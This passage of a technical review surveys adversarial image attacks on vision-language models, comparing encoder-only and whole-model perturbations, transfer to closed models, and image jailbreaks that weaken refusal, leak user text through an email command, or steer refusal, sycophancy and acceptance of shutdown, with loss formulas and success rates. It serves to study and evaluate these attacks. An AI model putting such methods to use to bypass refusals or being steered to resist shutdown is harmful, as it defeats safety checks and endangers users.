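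An encoder's measured weakness is a lower limit, because a better attack can raise it. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the group behind VEAttack, combined a push with a pull towards a very different embedding, made by averaging the embeddings of a group of ordinary photographs. It also gave more weight to the patches that the class token attends to most. On LLaVA-1.5-7B at 2/255, accuracy on VQAv2 fell to 33.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent under VEAttack, and the POPE score fell to 29.6, compared with 47.5. The newer attack used 50 per cent more steps, but it still did more damage when the two were compared with equal steps.

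### The encoder alone or the whole model

Researchers first attacked these models through the whole network. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) computed gradients through both the language model and the encoder of OpenFlamingo. They were concerned about honest users who receive a picture that someone else has altered. A perturbation budget of 1/255 reduced COCO caption scores from 84.0 to 9.6. A budget of 4/255 reduced them to 1.7, lower than the score of about 3 that human captions get when shuffled among the pictures.

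Such an attack directly lowers the probability of the right answer, so given enough computing time it should be at least as strong as an attack on the encoder, but the attacker has to choose a question and an answer in advance. Mei and colleagues compared the two approaches on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 4/255. They prepared pictures for one task and tested them on others. OK-VQA is a set of questions that also need outside knowledge.

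| Attack | Prepared for | COCO captions | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| Whole model | COCO captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| Whole model | VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| Whole model | OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| Encoder only | No particular task | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

On both sets of questions, the whole-model attack did the most damage when the attacker had prepared it for that set. When it was used on a task it wasn't prepared for, the encoder-only attack did more damage. On captions, the encoder-only attack did more damage than even the whole-model attack prepared for captions. A stronger whole-model attack, based on Schlarmann and Hein's, brought the caption score down to 3.1. A third party who puts an altered picture on a website usually cannot know what a user will ask about it, so the encoder-only figures are more relevant to that threat.

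That stronger attack would have needed an estimated 41.9 hours for the full COCO test, compared with 8.5 hours for VEAttack. The saving comes from the encoder's small size. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, examined four newer open models whose encoders hold between 1.6 and 18 per cent of the parameters. For two of them, leaving out the language model cut memory use from 44–47 per cent of an 80-gigabyte processor's memory to 13–16 per cent. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they produced an altered picture in about 100 seconds by attacking the encoder, while attacking the whole model for more than 20 minutes failed.

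Targeting the language model as well as the encoder may add little when the aim is only disruption. When Mei and colleagues shifted the language model's internal vectors along with the encoder's output, the attack took almost four times as long. At 4/255, the COCO caption score was 7.3, compared with 7.1 for the encoder-only attack, and the score on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, was 5.4 compared with 6.3.

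### Disrupting is easier than steering

Zini and colleagues tested both objectives on the same four models. They took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and randomly paired each with another. After each attack, the model described the altered picture in one sentence. A small language model then judged whether the description differed from the original (for a push) or matched the target picture (for a pull). The smallest budget was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255.

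| Model | Push succeeded | Pull succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

Raising the perturbation budget to 0.20 (51/255) changed these results less than one might expect. The pull succeeded in 25.0 per cent of cases on Qwen2.5-VL and 45.9 per cent on Granite-Vision, but only 1.6 per cent on Phi-3.5-Vision.

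There is reason for some caution about the high push rates. Even the smallest budget Zini and colleagues use is over one and a half times the usual 8/255, and the largest allows each value to change by a fifth of its full range, although they call the perturbations imperceptible. They report no test with random noise of the same size. A judge can also count two correct descriptions as different if each mentions a different part of the scene. VEAttack's results at 2/255 are therefore better evidence that tiny changes are enough, although they come from older models.

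The low pull rates may make Phi-3.5-Vision look safer than it is, because all the attacks ran for 50 steps and steering can take many more. When Schlarmann and Hein tried to make OpenFlamingo produce one exact sentence with a budget of 1/255, their success rate was zero after 10 steps, 12 per cent after 100 and 83 per cent after 5,000. Ordinary captions had already become much worse after 10 steps. Their attack went through the whole model and their success test was stricter, so the figures do not apply directly to Phi-3.5-Vision, but they show that a short test can miss a weakness to steering.

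Even a close match on one encoder may mean little on others. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, were among the first to steer multimodal models by moving an image's embedding toward a target. They chose a false caption and altered a photograph, within a budget of 8/255, to match the embedding of either the caption or a generated picture of the scene it described. On one version of CLIP, the photograph altered to match the caption directly had a similarity to it of 0.570, compared with 0.313 for the generated picture. The altered photograph therefore matched the caption better than a picture of the scene did, but only on that encoder.

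On other models, pictures altered to match the caption did worse than those altered to match the generated picture. Zhao and colleagues scored how similar each model's answer was to the false caption. Matching the generated picture raised the similarity score from 0.450 to 0.755 on BLIP, a captioning model, but only from 0.388 to 0.400 on LLaVA. To steer LLaVA further, they had to query it repeatedly and estimate the gradient from its answers, which raised the score to 0.542.

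### Pictures made on hardened encoders

The encoder an attacker uses to prepare a picture affects how well the attack transfers. Mei and colleagues attacked the original CLIP and two versions hardened through adversarial training, TeCoA and FARE, then tested the resulting pictures on several models. The figures are COCO caption scores, so a lower number means a more successful attack. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the two LLaVA models and 16/255 for the rest.

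| Encoder attacked | LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Adversarial images made on the original CLIP severely damaged the output of a model with that exact encoder but were nearly harmless to one with FARE. Images made on the hardened encoders did less damage to the model with the original CLIP but far more to every other model in the table. mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL still kept about two-thirds or more of their captioning scores, even at a fairly large perturbation budget.

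Mei and colleagues' explanation is that a hardened encoder is unaffected by many of the small pixel patterns that fool an ordinary one, so an attacker has to find changes that affect more general visual features, which other encoders also respond to. Their measurements fit this account. Perturbations made on FARE moved CLIP's patch tokens a long way, while those made on CLIP barely moved FARE's.

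Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in 2014. Pictures made on an adversarially trained digit classifier caused a 40.9 per cent error rate on an ordinary one, compared with 19.6 per cent in the other direction. With only two networks, though, this could mean that the ordinary classifier was easier to fool. The results on MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL are stronger evidence because the same target models were tested with pictures from all three sources. Publishing a hardened encoder may therefore protect the models that use it while giving attackers a better surrogate for attacking models that do not.

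### Why misperception is not a jailbreak

When a perturbation ruins a model's captions, the change to the picture is the cause, because the question and the weights stay the same. If the altered picture still looks normal to a person, the model has misperceived it. The distance between the embeddings of the original and altered pictures helps to explain the error, and the wrong caption confirms it.

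None of these experiments tested whether a model would answer a request it should refuse. The closest case is a targeted attack by Schlarmann and Hein, which made OpenFlamingo produce a false claim about vaccine side effects in 84 per cent of cases at 4/255. That attack used gradients from the whole model to force a particular sentence, and it involved no harmful request. VEAttack and the attacks by Zini and colleagues used only ordinary captions and questions.

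A refusal also depends on the user's words. If someone submits a forbidden request with a perturbed photograph of a dog, the vectors for the words of the request enter the language model unchanged. A model that mistakes the dog for a bus can still recognise the request and refuse it. To produce a jailbreak, the altered image vectors must change how later layers process those words.

The worked example helps to explain why a large movement may not be enough. Let $r$ be a score for how strongly the model tends to refuse, and let $h$ be its gradient with respect to the image vectors the language model receives. For a small change $\Delta H$ in those vectors,

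$$\Delta r \approx h\cdot\Delta H$$

A push makes $\Delta H$, the change in the encoder's output, large, but its objective doesn't align that change with $-h$, the direction that weakens refusal. A large change perpendicular to $h$ would leave $r$ about the same. Real attacks move the vectors too far for this approximation to be reliable, so a push could still weaken refusal by accident. Because a push doesn't specifically target refusal, jailbreaks that use perturbed images usually include the model's answer in the objective.

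Misperception can still defeat a safeguard that depends on what the picture shows. Zini and colleagues made Granite-Vision describe a military tank as an ambulance. A model that screens uploaded pictures for weapons could approve a picture altered this way, even if it still refused harmful requests as reliably as before. The opposite error could make it reject a harmless photograph.

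## Testing whether a perturbed image can override refusal

A perturbation designed only to move the encoder's output may leave a model's refusals intact. To jailbreak a model reliably, an attacker needs an objective that involves either the harmful answer or the harmful subject. Researchers published attacks of both kinds between June and September 2023.

### Aiming at the answer or at the subject

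A whole-model attack uses gradients through the encoder, the projector and the language model together. The attacker chooses target texts $y_1,\dots,y_m$ and looks for a picture that makes them likely:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(y_i \mid x+\delta,\, p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the user's text, which may be empty. For the target texts, some attackers choose whole sentences that the model should never write, while others choose only the opening words of a compliant answer, because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. The attacker then combines the picture with new requests. If the model answers them, the picture has weakened refusal more generally, beyond making the model reproduce the target texts.

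An encoder-only attack needs no access to the language model. It alters a harmless-looking picture so that its embedding moves towards that of a picture of something harmful. The attacker then asks a vague question about whatever the picture shows, so the harmful subject comes from the picture and the text contains nothing to refuse. This avoids a refusal learned on text, but it doesn't change how the model responds to a harmful request written out in full.

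### Making harmful text more likely

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, used 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as target outputs. They perturbed a photograph of a panda under three limits on the size of the change, and also made a picture from random noise with no limit. Their main test was on MiniGPT-4, an open model built on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. They paired each picture with 40 harmful instructions, drew ten answers to each, judged the answers by hand and reported the percentage that were harmful.

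| Picture | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered panda | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| No limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |

The target sentences were not about crime or disinformation, yet harmful answers rose in both categories, so the pictures did more than make the model repeat those sentences. But MiniGPT-4 was a weak test of refusal, since it already gave harmful answers to half of the requests about violence when shown an ordinary picture of a panda. The last column also seems to cover only three instructions, since its percentages are all multiples of one-thirtieth.

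Qi and colleagues also gave three models 1,225 text prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations, and scored the outputs with an automatic toxicity classifier. With a perturbed image, the share of toxic outputs rose from 34.8 to as much as 67.2 per cent on MiniGPT-4, and from 34.2 to 61.3 per cent on InstructBLIP, another model built on Vicuna. The most resistant model was a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, which had much more safety training. Its share rose from 9.2 per cent with the unaltered image to 30.3 per cent at 16/255 and 52.3 per cent at 32/255. Stronger refusal training on text seems to have made the attack harder without stopping it, although this LLaVA also had a different encoder and projector from the other two models.

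In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) took harmless conversations and tried to make each model reply with a particular toxic phrase. They counted an attempt as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere in the reply. The attack worked every time on LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4.

Carlini and colleagues set no effective limit on how much the image could change. They reported the average Euclidean length of the change, which was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA-Adapter. If the images were 224 pixels wide with values from 0 to 1, the typical change per value was about 0.6/255 for LLaVA and 2.6/255 for LLaMA-Adapter. They call LLaVA ten times as vulnerable as the other models, but the other models' averages are only three to four and a half times LLaVA's.

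A toxic word in reply to a harmless message shows that an attacker can control the output, which is not quite the same as getting the model to answer a forbidden request. The word search also misclassifies some replies. In the same paper's tests with text attacks, it counted as a success one reply in which Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was joking.

Those text attacks succeeded on Vicuna at most 8 per cent of the time, far less often than the image attacks, but much of the gap may come from poor methods of searching for text. Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2 in which they knew that a successful text existed, and the better of their two text attacks found one in only 11 per cent of them.

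### A later attack on small open models

Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, replaced the fixed budget with a penalty on the size of the change:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,L(x+\delta)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixel values, $L$ is the loss on the target sentences and $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a strong attack. They tested MiniGPT-4 and a version of BLIP-2, both built on a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. On a toxicity test like Qi and colleagues', their attack raised the share of toxic outputs from 33.7 to 69.2 per cent on BLIP-2 and from 28.0 to 66.4 per cent on MiniGPT-4. The best fixed-budget attack reached 64.0 and 57.1 per cent, respectively.

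Their own measurements do not support their description of the perturbations as imperceptible. Their BLIP-2 image scored 0.474 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, while the image perturbed within 16/255 scored 0.598. The new method therefore altered the image more.

Mia and Amini also perturbed pictures using 130 target answers about transport, then asked 150 transport questions. The share of answers that GPT-5 scored as harmful rose from 30.0 to 75.3 per cent on BLIP-2 and from 46.7 to 84.7 per cent on MiniGPT-4. These results extend the attack to a practical subject, but some of the rise may have little to do with refusal. In the paper's example from BLIP-2, a user asks how to roll through stop signs unnoticed. With the clean picture, the model only repeats the question, which is not a refusal. With the altered picture, it gives a list of steps, one of which is to come to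 a complete stop.

### A disguised picture and a harmless question

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, introduced the encoder-only jailbreak. They tried four kinds of target embedding: harmful text, a picture of harmful words, a picture of harmful objects, and a picture with both words and objects. They stopped each attack when the image's embedding was close enough to its target, and they report no fixed pixel budget for their main results. They made eight pictures for each of eight categories of forbidden content, paired them with generic questions and repeated every query 25 times. Three volunteers labelled the answers without seeing the inputs, and their labels agreed closely.

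| Target | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of objects | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

Text targets failed because CLIP places image and text embeddings in separate regions, even when their meanings match. Perturbing an image towards a text embedding probably moves its embedding far from those of real images, and the language model cannot interpret it.

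LLaMA-Adapter V2 looks more resistant, but Shayegani and colleagues warn against calling it safer. It understands images less well, so attacks that depend on it recognising a subject are more likely to fail.

The main results omit an important comparison with the model's response to the same question about the undisguised harmful picture. If the model answers that question too, there was no refusal to override, and the perturbation only hides the subject from people and image filters. Hiding the subject still matters for a service that screens uploads, but it requires a different remedy from a perturbation that removes a working refusal.

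### Steering other behaviour

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) applied one whole-model method to four goals, all on a LLaVA model built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They tried to make the model output one exact sentence, send the user's text to an attacker through an email command, comply with harmful requests, and answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

For the Eiffel Tower goal, the researchers first instructed the model in writing to treat the claim as fact, and recorded its next-token probabilities across many ordinary questions. They then searched for an image that produced the same probabilities without the instruction. For every goal, they tested the images on user prompts they had not used to create them.

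| Picture | Exact sentence | Leaked text | Jailbreak | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |
| Best text attack | 13.5% | 0% | 82% | – |

Bailey and colleagues judged the jailbreaks by hand on 100 requests and counted a reasonable effort to comply as a success. The rise from 4 to 8 per cent at 2/255 could easily be chance, unlike the jump at 4/255. The rate fell to 64 per cent with no limit on the perturbation, perhaps because the image made the model produce the target's opening words of agreement without an answer after them. A check for those opening words alone would have missed such failures.

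The false fact was much harder to plant than any of the other behaviours. The attack needed a budget of 64/255 to reach 70 per cent on a test of only 20 questions. The model then used the false fact to answer a related question, naming the Tiber as the river beside the tower. The image attack was only slightly better than the text attack for jailbreaks, but it was far better when the output had to be exact.

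Encoder-only pictures can also affect harmless tasks. Shayegani and colleagues had users ask for a cover letter, a shopping message or a note asking for a day off, with a picture that carried an attacker's hidden content. The content appeared in up to 81 per cent of LLaVA's answers on average and 42 per cent of LLaMA-Adapter V2's. Better refusal training would not have helped, because the requests themselves were harmless.

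### Copying a steering vector

Researchers can change a model's behaviour by editing its activations. They give it pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour, such as refusing and complying, and average the differences between the resulting activations to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the model runs strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens it. Both require access to the running model.

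Phute and Balakrishnan (2025), in *VISOR*, asked whether a picture could have the same effect. They looked for a picture $x^*$ that satisfies

$$h_l(x^*, p) \approx h_l(x_0, p) + \alpha v_l$$

for many user texts $p$. Here $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$, $x_0$ is a neutral picture, $v_l$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. Unlike a push on the encoder, this objective moves the language model's activations in a direction already known to affect refusal.

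They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B, which uses a SigLIP encoder, for refusal, acceptance of being shut down, and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). For each question, they offered two answers and measured the share of the probability that the model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Model | No steering | Raised by vector | Raised by picture | Lowered by vector | Lowered by picture |
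|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | LLaVA-1.5 | 64.3 | 93.4 | 83.1 | 33.4 | 41.7 |
| Refusal | Idefics2 | 52.0 | 81.7 | 94.0 | 30.0 | 23.1 |
| Accepting shutdown | LLaVA-1.5 | 52.3 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 41.0 | 37.2 |
| Accepting shutdown | Idefics2 | 45.6 | 62.5 | 67.5 | 31.3 | 34.4 |
| Sycophancy | LLaVA-1.5 | 69.1 | 72.6 | 69.8 | 39.4 | 39.3 |
| Sycophancy | Idefics2 | 75.5 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 36.7 | 39.4 |

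The pictures' effect was close to that of the vectors in most cases and sometimes larger. The pictures could strengthen refusal as well as weaken it, so confusion alone cannot explain the result. They also changed the models' scores on about 14,000 unrelated exam questions by no more than 0.3 percentage points, which is further evidence against general damage to the models' abilities.

But a shift in probability between two prepared answers does not show what a model would write when answering freely. The pictures were also far from ordinary photographs. The follow-up, *VISOR++* (Balakrishnan and Phute, 2025), let every pixel take any value because the task did not require a particular picture. It also produced single pictures that lowered refusal on both models at once, to 35.3 on LLaVA-1.5 and 29.0 on Idefics2.

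### Four controls

The success rate with a perturbed picture mixes several effects. A tester can separate them by repeating the same requests with no image, a blank image, an ordinary photograph, and that photograph with random noise. Let $A$ be the attack success rate under each condition, $x$ the photograph, $\delta$ the perturbation and $n$ random noise with the same size limit. Then

$$\begin{aligned}A(x+\delta)-A(\text{none}) ={}& [A(\text{blank})-A(\text{none})] + [A(x)-A(\text{blank})]\\ &+ [A(x+n)-A(x)] + [A(x+\delta)-A(x+n)]\end{aligned}$$

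The first bracket measures the effect of adding any image, which is the subject of *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026). The second measures the effect of what the photograph shows, and the third measures the effect of noisy pixels. Only the last bracket measures the effect of the computed pattern.

Suppose a model complies with 10 per cent of requests with no image, 25 per cent with a blank one, 25 per cent with a photograph, 30 per cent with added noise and 60 per cent with the perturbation. The perturbation then accounts for 30 points of the 50-point rise in compliance. The other 20 points would have appeared without any attack on the encoder.

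Some models won't run without an image. For these, the tester can run the language model alone if the developers left it unchanged when they added the encoder, as with MiniGPT-4. If an attack has no pixel limit, a picture of random pixels is a better comparison than the photograph. A test of an encoder-only attack also needs the undisguised target picture as a comparison.

None of the main published results include all four controls.

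| Work | No image | Blank image | Random noise | Ordinary photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Carlini and colleagues | No | No | As starting pictures, with no separate rate | No |
| Shayegani and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Bailey and colleagues | For the text attack only | No | No | Yes |
| Mia and Amini | No | No | No | Yes |
| Phute and Balakrishnan | No | Grey with added noise | No separate test | No |
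| Balakrishnan and Phute | No | Grey with added noise | Yes, on other models | No |

The missing controls matter most where the starting rate was high. Noise is unlikely to explain a rise as large as the one Bailey and colleagues reported, from 4 to 92 per cent, since the perturbation at 2/255 did almost nothing and ordinary noise is much weaker than a computed pattern. The rise Qi and colleagues reported for disinformation at 16/255, from 48.9 to 58.9 per cent, is much less secure because random noise on the panda might have produced part of it.

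Testing from only one starting image can also give misleading results. *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that success rates varied a lot with the starting image, and that the image with the lowest loss was not reliably the most effective. A tester should therefore try several starting images and measure the answers to each.

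### How far results on older models apply

Researchers still use models from 2023. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) tests InstructBLIP, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and reports an 83 per cent success rate on InstructBLIP using gradients estimated from queries. These models take little compute to run, and many earlier results are available for comparison.

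These results are good evidence that a picture can weaken a refusal learned on text. The Llama 2 results are the most useful because that model had extensive safety training and refused most requests before the attack. The method is not specific to old models, since anyone with the weights of a newer open model can compute the same gradients.

The success rates don't carry over to current models. LLaVA-1.5 learned to refuse almost entirely from text, while a current developer may have included images in refusal training, changed the encoder and added filters around the model, all of which could make an attack harder. Better image understanding could make attacks easier, if LLaMA-Adapter V2 resisted them because it understood images poorly.

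Newer encoders also differ in how easily a perturbation can make them represent one image more like another. In tests by Zini and colleagues, such perturbations succeeded far more often on Granite-Vision than on Phi-3.5-Vision. An encoder-only jailbreak depends on this effect, so it may be much harder on some models, but the tests did not measure refusal.

The university news article *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) presents the JaiLIP results as a warning to businesses that use small models for customer service and accounting. The concern is reasonable for any service that runs an open model, because an attacker can prepare pictures on an identical copy. But BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 are research models from 2023, and results on them don't show how often the attack would work on the model a business uses now.

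*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes the newer models Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL, and *PHANTOM* (2026) sends attack images to closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both papers largely test transfer. To measure how far a perturbed image can weaken refusal in a current open model, a tester has to make new images using that model's own weights, because an image made on LLaVA-1.5 may fail there only because it did not transfer.

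## Testing whether an attack carries over to unseen models

Published results on whether attacks transfer from a surrogate to other models seem to conflict. The subtitle of *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) gives a success rate of over 90 per cent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) worked with more than 40 open models and found almost no transfer.

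Both results can be right, because the 2025 paper counts false descriptions and Schaeffer and colleagues count harmful answers. A false description transfers if the target encodes the altered picture roughly as the surrogate does, since the language model then describes what its image vectors represent, as usual. For a jailbreak to transfer, the picture must also change how an unfamiliar language model responds to a request it would normally refuse.

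### The same answer under different scoring rules

M-Attack, a 2025 method, alters a photograph so that models describe a different, target picture. A judge model scores how well the answer matches the target, and a score above 0.3 counts as success. A stricter measure checks the answer for keywords that people wrote for each target picture, with separate success thresholds of a quarter, half and all of the keywords. *V-Attack* (2025), which tries to change one object in a picture, scores each answer 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success or 0 for failure, and reports the average.

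Suppose the target picture shows a dog catching a frisbee on a beach, and the model describes a dog in a park. The description contains one of the three keywords, so it passes the one-quarter threshold but fails the other two. A judge might well score it above 0.3, and a judge using V-Attack's scale might give it half a point.

Jailbreak scores differ from description scores, which don't involve refusals. To score jailbreaks, Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and how helpful each answer was, so a confused answer or a vague agreement scores low.

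### False descriptions on closed models

M-Attack compares random parts of two pictures on several surrogate encoders. Its objective is roughly

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(E_j(T(x+\delta)),\; E_j(T'(x'))\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ the target picture, $E_j$ one of the surrogate encoders, and $T$ and $T'$ random crops. The average runs over encoders and crops. This is the pull towards a chosen picture described earlier, applied to many pairs of crops.

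Several methods have built on it. FOA-Attack also matches the patch tokens, and MPCAttack adds surrogates of other kinds to the CLIP encoders. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also aims to improve the transfer of attacks prepared on encoders. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents M-Attack-V2 and compares it with earlier methods on six closed models, using 100 pairs of pictures and a budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates in per cent under the 0.3 rule. Its last column gives the share of the models' answers under M-Attack-V2 that contained every keyword.

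| Model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | MPCAttack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, all keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 44 | 48 | 60 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 45 | 38 | 61 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 22 | 49 | 76 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 87 | 98 | 97 | 48 |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 97 | 100 | 98 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 92 | 100 | 95 | 35 |

False descriptions clearly transfer to current closed models, but the rate changes by a factor of two to four depending on the rule for counting a success. The quarter-of-keywords rule is too lenient. AttackVLM, the 2023 attack by Zhao, Pang and colleagues, succeeded in at most 5 per cent of cases on these models under the 0.3 rule, yet 11 to 18 per cent of its answers contained a quarter of the keywords. Much of that is probably coincidence, so a score of 15 per cent under this rule is little evidence that an attack works.

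Perturbation size matters as much as the rule. Zhao, Li and colleagues repeated the test with smaller perturbation budgets on five of the models, and separately with 1,000 image pairs at 16/255.

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 44 | 68 | 53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 51 | 64 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 49 | 58 | 61 |
| Grok 4.7 | 57 | 98 | 100 | 97 |
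| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 69 | 94 | 88 |

The two tables seem to report the same test but give different figures, 60 and 68 per cent on Astra and 76 and 58 per cent on Luna. With 100 pairs, chance could easily explain the gap on Astra but is less likely to explain the one on Luna. The 1,000-pair results are the safest estimates, and a ten-point difference between two methods in the first table is weak evidence that one is better.

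A budget of 16/255 is also large enough for people to notice some of the changes. In a user study, participants who knew that some pictures were altered picked out 42 per cent of M-Attack-V2's pictures at 16/255 and 27 per cent at 8/255. They also wrongly flagged 2 and 7 per cent of the unaltered pictures, respectively. People who weren't looking for tampering would presumably notice fewer of the altered ones.

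Newer models are not always harder to fool. OpenAI's GPT-6 models are considerably more resistant than GPT-4o and GPT-5, on which M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 99 per cent and 96 to 100 per cent of cases respectively. Anthropic's models became less resistant, with the success rate rising from 67 per cent on Claude 3.7 to 97 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers used a different judge for the older models, but that is unlikely to explain changes of 30 points or more in opposite directions. A new encoder, a different way of resizing pictures or training on perturbed pictures could each explain OpenAI's improvement, but these tests do not show which is responsible.

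Longer reasoning gave little protection. OpenAI's o3, which can reason about pictures step by step, gave the false description in 98 per cent of cases. Some of its answers mentioned odd visual artefacts but still described the target picture. GPT-5 gave false descriptions at almost the same rate at low, medium and high reasoning effort. This makes sense if the encoder has already replaced the evidence the model needs to reason correctly.

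These rates measure rough descriptions, so they are weak evidence about attacks that need exact output, such as the commands that Chen and colleagues' perturbations rarely produced.

### Jailbreaks that worked only on the attacked model

Schaeffer and colleagues used the same kind of whole-model objective as earlier white-box jailbreaks. They searched for one image that made harmful, useful answers likely across many requests, and summed the loss over all the models under attack. Most of these models came from Prismatic, a family whose members differ in controlled ways. Each Prismatic model paired a vision component (CLIP, SigLIP, or SigLIP with DINOv2) with a language model such as Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral or Gemma.

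The researchers attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded on the model it was prepared on, including with new requests, but none carried over to another model to any useful degree, even when the two models shared an encoder or a language model. They then prepared pictures on three groups of eight models. Each picture jailbroke all eight models in its group and failed on every model outside that group.

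The attack transferred only to models that were nearly copies of the attacked model. In these tests, the attacked model's answers scored about 87.5 per cent for being harmful and helpful.

| Relation between attacked and target model | Score on the target |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, target trained on additional data | Rose from about 15 to 40–60 per cent |
| Same model, trained for three passes through the data instead of one | About 40 per cent, against about 30 without an attack |
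| Same starting weights, target trained in two stages instead of one | No transfer |
| Eight near-copies attacked together | Close to the maximum, except on the two-stage model |

The two-stage model is the most informative case because it began with the same encoder, language model and projector weights as the one-stage model, yet even an image that worked on eight closely related models failed on it. One-stage training updates the projector and the language model together from the start, whereas two-stage training, as in LLaVA, updates the projector alone first, so the projector's weights have already changed when the language model starts training. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way image vectors enter the language model is critical to transfer.

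They also say they are not claiming that transferable jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and thought that preparing the pictures differently might have changed the outcome.

### A jailbreak that transferred to some models

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, by Cui, Li and colleagues, describes such an attack. Their method, UltraBreak, prepares one picture on a single surrogate model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and uses the same picture with every request. It differs in three ways from the attacks that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

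One difference is that UltraBreak restricts the picture. It keeps changing the picture's position, angle and size during preparation, so the attack can't rely on a pattern that works only at one exact position. It also penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

The loss is different too. The usual loss rewards the surrogate for producing one exact sequence of words. UltraBreak instead compares meanings, using

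$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-\cos(\mu_t,\, \bar e_t)\big), \qquad \mu_t = \sum_{w} P_t(w)\, e_w$$

Here $e_w$ is the vector of word $w$ and $P_t(w)$ is the probability the surrogate gives it at position $t$, so $\mu_t$ is the average vector of the predicted next word. The vector $\bar e_t$ is a weighted mix of the target words from position $t$ onwards. A word close in meaning to the target counts as a partial match, so many different compliant answers can lower the loss.

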